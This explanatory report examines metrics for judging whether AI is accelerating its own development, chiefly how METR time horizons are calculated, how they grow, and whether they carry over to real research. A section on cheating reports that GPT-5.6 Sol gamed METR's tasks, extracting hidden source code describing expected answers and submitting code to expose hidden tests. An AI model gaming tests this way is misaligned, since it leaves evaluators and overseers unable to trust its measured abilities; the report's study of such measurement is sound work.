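# Metrics for judging how close AI is to speeding up its own development

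## What a self-improvement cycle is and what a metric could show about it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better, including ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models for part of this work. This could create a self-improvement cycle, in which AI does AI R&D, the resulting AI does it better, and progress speeds up. In the 1960s, the computer scientist I. J. Good described an extreme version. He thought a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even more intelligent one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

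Many writers call the cycle "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the definitions. Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for development that needs no humans, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A measurement can show whether the cycle is happening under one of these definitions without showing whether it is happening under another, so it helps to break the cycle into parts before measuring it.

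### What the work consists of

Research scientists and research engineers drive most research at the leading companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. The engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets.

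*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work into four stages. Suppose a scientist suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. First, she decides whether this idea deserves a test ahead of many others. Second, she designs the experiment, which means writing code and preparing two versions of the data. Third, she runs it, perhaps across hundreds of chips, and steps in when something breaks. Finally, she analyses the result to decide whether the gain is real and would hold in a much larger model.

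AI does some parts of AI development far better than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. Programs can quickly check most of the work of carrying out experiments, while choosing goals depends on expert judgement, and sometimes nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

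### The loop, one step at a time

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the cycle as a chain of inputs and outputs. In plain terms it runs like this:

1. A more capable model supplies more research labour. The company can run many copies of it at once, so the amount of labour depends on how good each copy is and on how many chips are free to run copies.
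2. More research labour adds to total research effort. Effort also includes the human researchers and the experiment compute, meaning the calculation available for testing ideas. Twice the labour with the same chips will usually give less than twice the effort.
3. More effort produces software progress, which is improvement in methods that lets the same training compute (the calculation used to train a model) yield a better model. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier, but in most industries that economists have studied, ideas get harder to find.
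4. Better methods, together with training compute, produce a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

Each link usually passes on less than it receives, but sometimes more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the strengths of the links to get the strength of the loop. If one link's strength is close to zero, the loop will be very weak, however strong the other links are. Most metrics track only one link, so they can't show how strong the whole loop is.

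In a slower loop, better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train even better models. This loop can speed up AI progress even if AI contributes nothing to research, so the causes of any observed acceleration are hard to separate.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Capability is what a model can do, usually on a test, while use is how much work people give it. Cost, habit, security rules and mistrust all limit use, so a company may keep people in a job that a model could do.

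AI use is also a poor guide to researcher uplift, which is how many times faster a researcher would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

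The acceleration factor measures how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. It is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. The baseline has to be reported with the number, because a factor of two since last year is a very different finding from a factor of two since 2022. Researchers who work four times faster do not make progress four times faster if they still wait for the same chips, and economists have several competing formulas for converting researcher speed into overall progress. Progress can also speed up without any uplift from AI, because the company hired more people or bought more hardware.

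The last thing to measure is whether the speed-up sustains itself. This depends on how the rate of progress changes as the technology improves while inputs from outside the loop stay the same, so a single measurement of the rate cannot show it, even if the rate is high.

### Three milestones

People tend to conflate three events when they discuss the cycle. Noticeable acceleration means that AI is making AI progress measurably faster. Full automation means that AI can do all AI R&D without human researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up without more compute or staff.

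Anthropic's AI development in late 2026 may be an example of noticeable acceleration. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted from that report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

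A doubling of that kind could happen while people remain indispensable. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over one research activity after another, but human researchers keep finding that further progress needs something new from them. Progress could then be very rapid even if full automation were still far off. It is also a mistake to assume that acceleration begins only with full automation. METR (2026) argued that Anthropic, in a February risk report, had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point.

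Fully automating AI research would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought this step was unquestionable. If a laboratory replaced every researcher with AI that did equally good work at equal cost, research would at first continue at the same pace. Whether it then sped up would depend on whether better tools increased progress more than harder problems slowed it.

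Suppose the laboratory has just doubled the efficiency of its training methods, which took 12 months, and its compute is fixed. The next doubling has to add twice as much efficiency as the last one, so assume it needs twice as many discoveries. If each doubling lets the AI make discoveries 2.5 times as fast, the next doubling takes 9.6 months, the one after takes 7.7, and progress accelerates. If each doubling makes discovery only 1.6 times as fast, the next takes 15 months, the one after takes nearly 19, and progress slows even though no humans are involved. If the discovery rate exactly doubles each time, every doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

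A laboratory that still employed people could cross that dividing line if AI strengthened the rest of the process enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition in a different way. In its account, the runaway phase starts when the gains to future research outweigh the growing difficulty, whatever the system's level of intelligence. The milestones therefore need not arrive in a fixed order.

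AI could cross the threshold for a self-improvement cycle only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For instance, AI might be very good at improving the low-level code that keeps chips busy. If that code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can double its efficiency once but can't improve it further.

Self-sustaining acceleration is also hard to measure because the condition for it assumes fixed compute, while actual compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers can't observe a leading company going a year without new chips, so they have to use a model to infer what would happen if it did.

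### Two invented laboratories

In laboratory A, AI writes 99% of the code, and engineers finish in an afternoon what used to take a week. But the laboratory only has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and its engineers already wrote enough code to keep those chips busy before they had AI. The queue of experiments gets longer, but the laboratory still runs 100 a month and the experiments are no better, so progress is no faster than before.

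Laboratory B also runs 100 experiments a month, and people write nearly all of its code. About five of those experiments used to lead to a useful improvement. Now the staff ask an AI system which experiments to run, and about ten lead to one. If the improvements are as large as before, the laboratory is progressing twice as fast.

| Quantity | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Excellent at coding | Excellent at choosing experiments |
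| Use, as share of code | 99% | About 2% |
| Researcher uplift | Large for coding, none for finished research | Hard to express: faster work with the old choices would not match it |
| Acceleration factor | 1 | 2 |
| Self-sustaining | No | Unknown |

Ranking the two laboratories by the share of code written by AI would put them in the wrong order. Laboratory B's progress has noticeably accelerated, though it is nowhere near full automation. Its next model might choose even better, but a success rate that started at 5% can rise at most twentyfold, so better choices alone cannot sustain acceleration forever.

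The example of laboratory A assumes that the engineers' spare time is useless. Real companies may differ, because their engineers might use that time to think harder about each experiment or to find experiments that need less compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether extra research labour can replace compute, but their two ways of setting up the calculation gave conflicting answers. Constraints other than chips can also matter. At Anthropic, a surge in new code made human code review a bottleneck.

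### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the development it is meant to detect, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Capability tests are leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it for that task. Internal company records are mostly lagging indicators. For example, Toner and colleagues note that if AI took over research quickly, a company might sideline its human researchers before its employment figures changed.

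Early signals are less certain, because a capability may never be used, and its use may never lead to progress. A measured rise in the rate of progress is much better evidence of a real change, but it takes time to collect, and by then the acceleration has begun. Whether a signal counts as early or late depends on what it is compared with. Researcher uplift lags behind capability but can still give early notice of faster progress overall.

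Tests may also give warning too late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that data about the top might arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next.

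Companies need the warning because safeguards take time to build. Chan and colleagues note that a company may have to determine whether human review is keeping up with AI-generated work, and whether to put more into safety research and oversight. The company should discover any shortfall before AI is producing most of the research. Several companies have also tied stricter precautions to thresholds for AI R&D, and a late measurement would mean those precautions start too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR did not publish that judgement until November 5.

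Governments are slower still, and they see less because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. A large acceleration could therefore happen with few outward signs. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A good leading indicator eases the dilemma by letting them make cheap preparations first and expensive ones later.

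A metric will not end the argument about where AI is heading. Participants at the workshop fell roughly into two groups, and each could explain away data that didn't fit its expectations. Those who expected fast progress saw a model's failures as a software problem that someone would soon fix, while those who expected a plateau saw its successes as a sign that the easy tasks were running out. A metric is most useful in this argument if both groups say beforehand what result would change their minds.

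The proposed metrics fall into six families, listed here roughly from leading to lagging:

- Time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- Capability indexes combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one statistical score.
- Tests of research work give models pieces of AI R&D, such as speeding up a training program or reproducing a published result, and grade what they produce.
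- Records of AI use inside companies cover such things as the share of code that AI writes, the compute it consumes and the decisions that staff leave to it.
- Estimates of researcher uplift come from surveys, from controlled experiments and from inferences about output.
- Measured rates of progress compare how fast models or training methods are improving now with how fast they improved in an earlier period.

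## Time horizons: how they are calculated and how fast they grow

For anyone who hasn't seen a benchmark's questions, a time horizon is easier to understand than a score because it is measured in human working time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has about even odds of completing the tasks in METR's collection that take people two hours. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, with a chart of models' horizons against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

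### Choosing the tasks and timing people

For most of 2026, METR's collection had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. A typical task is to write a particular function or to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Each task is self-contained and scored by a program, so METR can run it many times without a human judge. This makes the tasks tidier than most real work. METR rates each one on 16 signs of "messiness". The average task has 3.2 of them, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and none has more than eight.

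METR then pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing a task faster than anyone else. Each task typically gets about four attempts.

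The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. METR's data suit the geometric mean because people's speeds tend to differ by multiples, and one very slow person would distort an ordinary average. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded.

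These times could be too short or too long. The speed bonus encourages people to work unusually fast, and leaving out failed attempts removes people who might have needed much longer. Both make tasks look shorter than they are. But the contractors start each task without context, and an employee who already knew the project would need less time. METR thinks its times are probably too long for this reason. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

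### Fitting the curve

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust the set-up using a small, separate group of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main collection. Automated searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

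METR now has a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. It fits a logistic curve to them, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the formula in a form equivalent to this:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The logarithm log₂ rises by one whenever the time doubles. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and because exp(0) is 1, the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the model's results.

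Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

Suppose an invented model has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set P(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

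exp(−0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t)) = 0.25

log₂ h − log₂ t = ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31

The task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours. Since 2 to the power of 2.31 is nearly 5, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

The gap between the two horizons widens as b falls. The same four-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 92 minutes if b were 1, but only 22 minutes if b were 0.4. Real models can have curves that flat. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon matters much more to someone who needs dependable work.

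The 80% horizon is also less reliable. In a January 2026 note for METR on the measure's limitations, Kwa called it "kind of an afterthought". He recommended a more flexible curve for measuring high success rates, but METR had too few tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. In the invented example, the 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds. If the scoring program were broken on two of every hundred tasks that short, no model could show 99% success on them.

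METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve, and records how much the horizon changes. Kwa put the total at roughly 300,000 fits. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but does not account for errors in the human times.

### How to read a horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI runs. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 confused the two in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), which said that METR's test measures how many hours a model can keep working without human help. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need well under an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

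At its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If every attempt were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have had the same result on every run, but 83% did. A second try therefore helps a model less than the 50% figure suggests.

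A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault, so later steps depend on what the person learned earlier.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR said it was fairly confident only that there were between one and four doublings a year.

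In January 2026 METR replaced its task collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the number of tasks grew from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The new collection gave faster growth for recent years:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
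|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The last two columns differ because the tasks changed, not the models. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

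METR published its next update on November 20. *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a broader set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than any task in the earlier collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Others depend on judgement, and models did worse on those. On the main measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes these figures to the technology publication The Information.

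A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The estimates of seven months, about four months (the 131 days since 2023) and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they can't be read together as a record of steady acceleration. METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 was a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is already faster than November's rate. The figures suggest that growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, but they are much weaker evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

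### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails a good share of the longest tasks. Once it passes most of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than any in the data, and one or two results can shift that point a lot. The table gives estimates on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and the last column divides the top of each confidence interval by the estimate.

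| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

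The jump in the last row reflects saturation, which means that the best models nearly complete the test. Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Two days later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the estimate as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and warned against taking the number literally.

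The new interval was still very wide, with a top more than 12 times its bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, that many doublings take nearly 16 months. Readers could conclude from the estimate that Opus 4.6 was far beyond GPT-4, but not whether it was ahead of or behind a model released half a year earlier or later.

Adding more long tasks had already narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, the top of which fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original collection to 2.3 times on the larger January collection. But METR had timed people completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. A week-long task is expensive to time even once, let alone with several people, some of whom will fail.

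In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The November collection allows for longer horizons because it includes tasks that the models can fail. But Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates, so METR knows less precisely how long those tasks take a person.

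### When models cheat

In June 2026 METR ran into a different problem when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that would reveal a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

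METR therefore had to decide how to treat those runs, and the horizon depended heavily on that decision. 新智元 reported estimates from 11.3 to 270 hours, with uncertainty running from 5 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Even 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task in the collection, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Both obvious ways to score a run in which the model cheats are flawed. If METR counts the run as a success, it credits the model with work it did not do. If METR counts it as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different time horizon under different instructions.

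Models cheat at different rates, so applying the same rule to all of them can still distort comparisons. If one model cheats far more than earlier models, the choice of rule changes the apparent rate of progress as well as that model's score. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings.

### The trend is sturdier than the level

Most other errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including uncertainty from failed attempts, tasks that very few people tried and tasks whose length was only estimated. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between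 people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

By the formula, if every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. A forecast of when models will reach a particular horizon would be off by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate.

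The same reasoning also limits the effect of a larger error on forecasts. Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. A model with an 80% chance on a typical task can gain at most 20 percentage points on an easier one but lose up to 80 on a harder one, so the variation lowers its average success rate. Moss found that correcting for this would change forecasts by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the November rate.

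The error may not be that large. Nguyen and Fithian also built a model in which tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For the strongest AI systems, this model's success curves nearly matched those from a version of METR's method that gives every system the same slope.

Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that METR's formula distorts some horizons more than others. The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve shaped by the data. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the line on all 12 of their measures. It was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take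 two.

Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. It matters little for recent models, but nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising evenly with task length beyond a day. If difficulty levelled off again among week-long tasks, a modest improvement in ability would raise horizons sharply, while a steep rise in difficulty would slow their growth.

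In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong writer shash42 raised a more basic objection, arguing that exponential growth follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, each additional success multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, so a model that solves one more task than the last will appear to continue the straight line on METR's chart. METR also tends to add models that it expects to set a record, and developers train their models to improve on this kind of task.

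This is a fair warning about the chart's shape, but the formula can't determine the pace of growth. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the success curves, and the line would go flat if new models stopped solving longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a unitless general ability score for each system. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's numbers. The models have improved steadily on these tasks, whether or not "hours of human work" is the best unit for measuring the improvement. The rest of the objection is about scope, because the trend describes the best models on work that companies are trying hard to automate.

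The level of a time horizon is much less reliable than its growth rate. Alexander Barry of METR estimated in March 2026 that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The testing software can also matter. When METR reran the same tasks with a new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, although much of that may be chance. The figure of "about a working week" for GPT-6 Astra is best read as a rough estimate, and a difference of 20% or 30% between two models means very little.

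Horizons have been doubling at least once every seven months or so, and probably about every three to five months since 2023. This trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon because it averages over many models and because errors that affect all tasks alike cancel out. Errors that grow with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its most capable people. If METR had, the long tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. The estimated times in the November collection could cause the opposite error. If experts overestimate week-long tasks by more than they overestimate day-long ones, part of the latest growth in horizons comes from their estimates rather than from the models.

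## Whether time horizons carry over to real AI research

Forecasters care about time horizons mainly because of where the trend seems to lead. The argument from horizons to automated research has three premises:

1. The horizons of the best models will keep doubling at something like the present rate.
2. Horizons on test tasks rise in step with the length of real research work that AI can do.
3. At some horizon, AI can do all AI R&D.

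If all three are true, arithmetic gives a date for full automation. A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a week would have to grow 50-fold to reach a year. That is 5.6 doublings, which take 20 months at METR's November rate and a little over three years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used this kind of reasoning heavily. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

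### Whether the trend will continue

Time horizons have grown for years while models and training methods changed a great deal, and the growth has tended to speed up. Cautious forecasts have turned out too low. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year, but within weeks she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

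The main reason for doubt is that some of the recent growth in time horizons may come from a source that will run out. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts and suits tasks that a program can score. While reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, companies could multiply it without a bigger budget. Raising the share from 2% to 50% is a 25-fold increase, but from 50% it can at most double. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute, and horizon growth might return to its earlier pace.

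That would push back the predicted date without refuting the conclusion, because even at the older pace, time horizons would reach a working year in a little over three years. The premise fails only if growth slows to well below the older pace.

Forecasts of ever-faster growth have a worse record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), another LessWrong user pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth as long. Steady doubling is therefore a safer assumption than doubling that keeps getting faster.

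### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

METR's tasks are tidier than real research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with running five projects at once in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. Colleagues may also reject work that passes an automatic test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

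The forecast can still hold if a gap of this kind stays proportionally the same. Suppose AI can do real tasks only a tenth as long as the test tasks it can do. If both lengths double together, AI will reach any given length on real tasks 3.3 doublings later than on test tasks, or 12 months later at METR's November rate. A gap that keeps widening would weaken the argument much more.

OpenAI has published estimates of how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

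These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI did not time people doing these tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company produced similar figures for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each delegated task had succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point covering fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use an updated version of the method.

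Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because they struggle with research whose results are unclear. An AI judge may also wrongly accept work that only looks finished.

METR's success formula can convert the published rates into rough time horizons. The calculation treats every task in a band as having the band's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

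| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November results but faster than the long-run doubling time of seven months. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed.

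The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside its range. If October's rate for the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only five minutes.

### When the tasks change

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, suppose researchers delegated only monitoring tasks, with a fixed success rate of 79%, and inference and serving tasks, with a fixed rate of 25%. Increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the average success rate from 30% to 47%.

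Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents to monitor runs, which they do well, grew notably from January to August.

The mix can also shift toward harder work. When people trust agents more, they may give them harder tasks, including harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate then understates the improvement. Users outside the company have become more ambitious. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A model estimated those durations too, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted.

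So far, the five-month doubling time combines the effects of changes in the agents and changes in which tasks people delegate to them. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a representative set of tasks saved from March. It could also publish success rates for each kind of work in both months and calculate what October's average would have been with March's mix of tasks.

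### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) used such data to argue against this whole style of forecasting. He compared horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmarks. The projections convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which published its data with the model Gemini 4 Argon. The corresponding ratios for the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114.

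Naam also projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates must have been about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's published rates imply a similar horizon of 16 minutes.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast by five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's November rate or about three years at the older rate. Naam argues the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projected horizon did.

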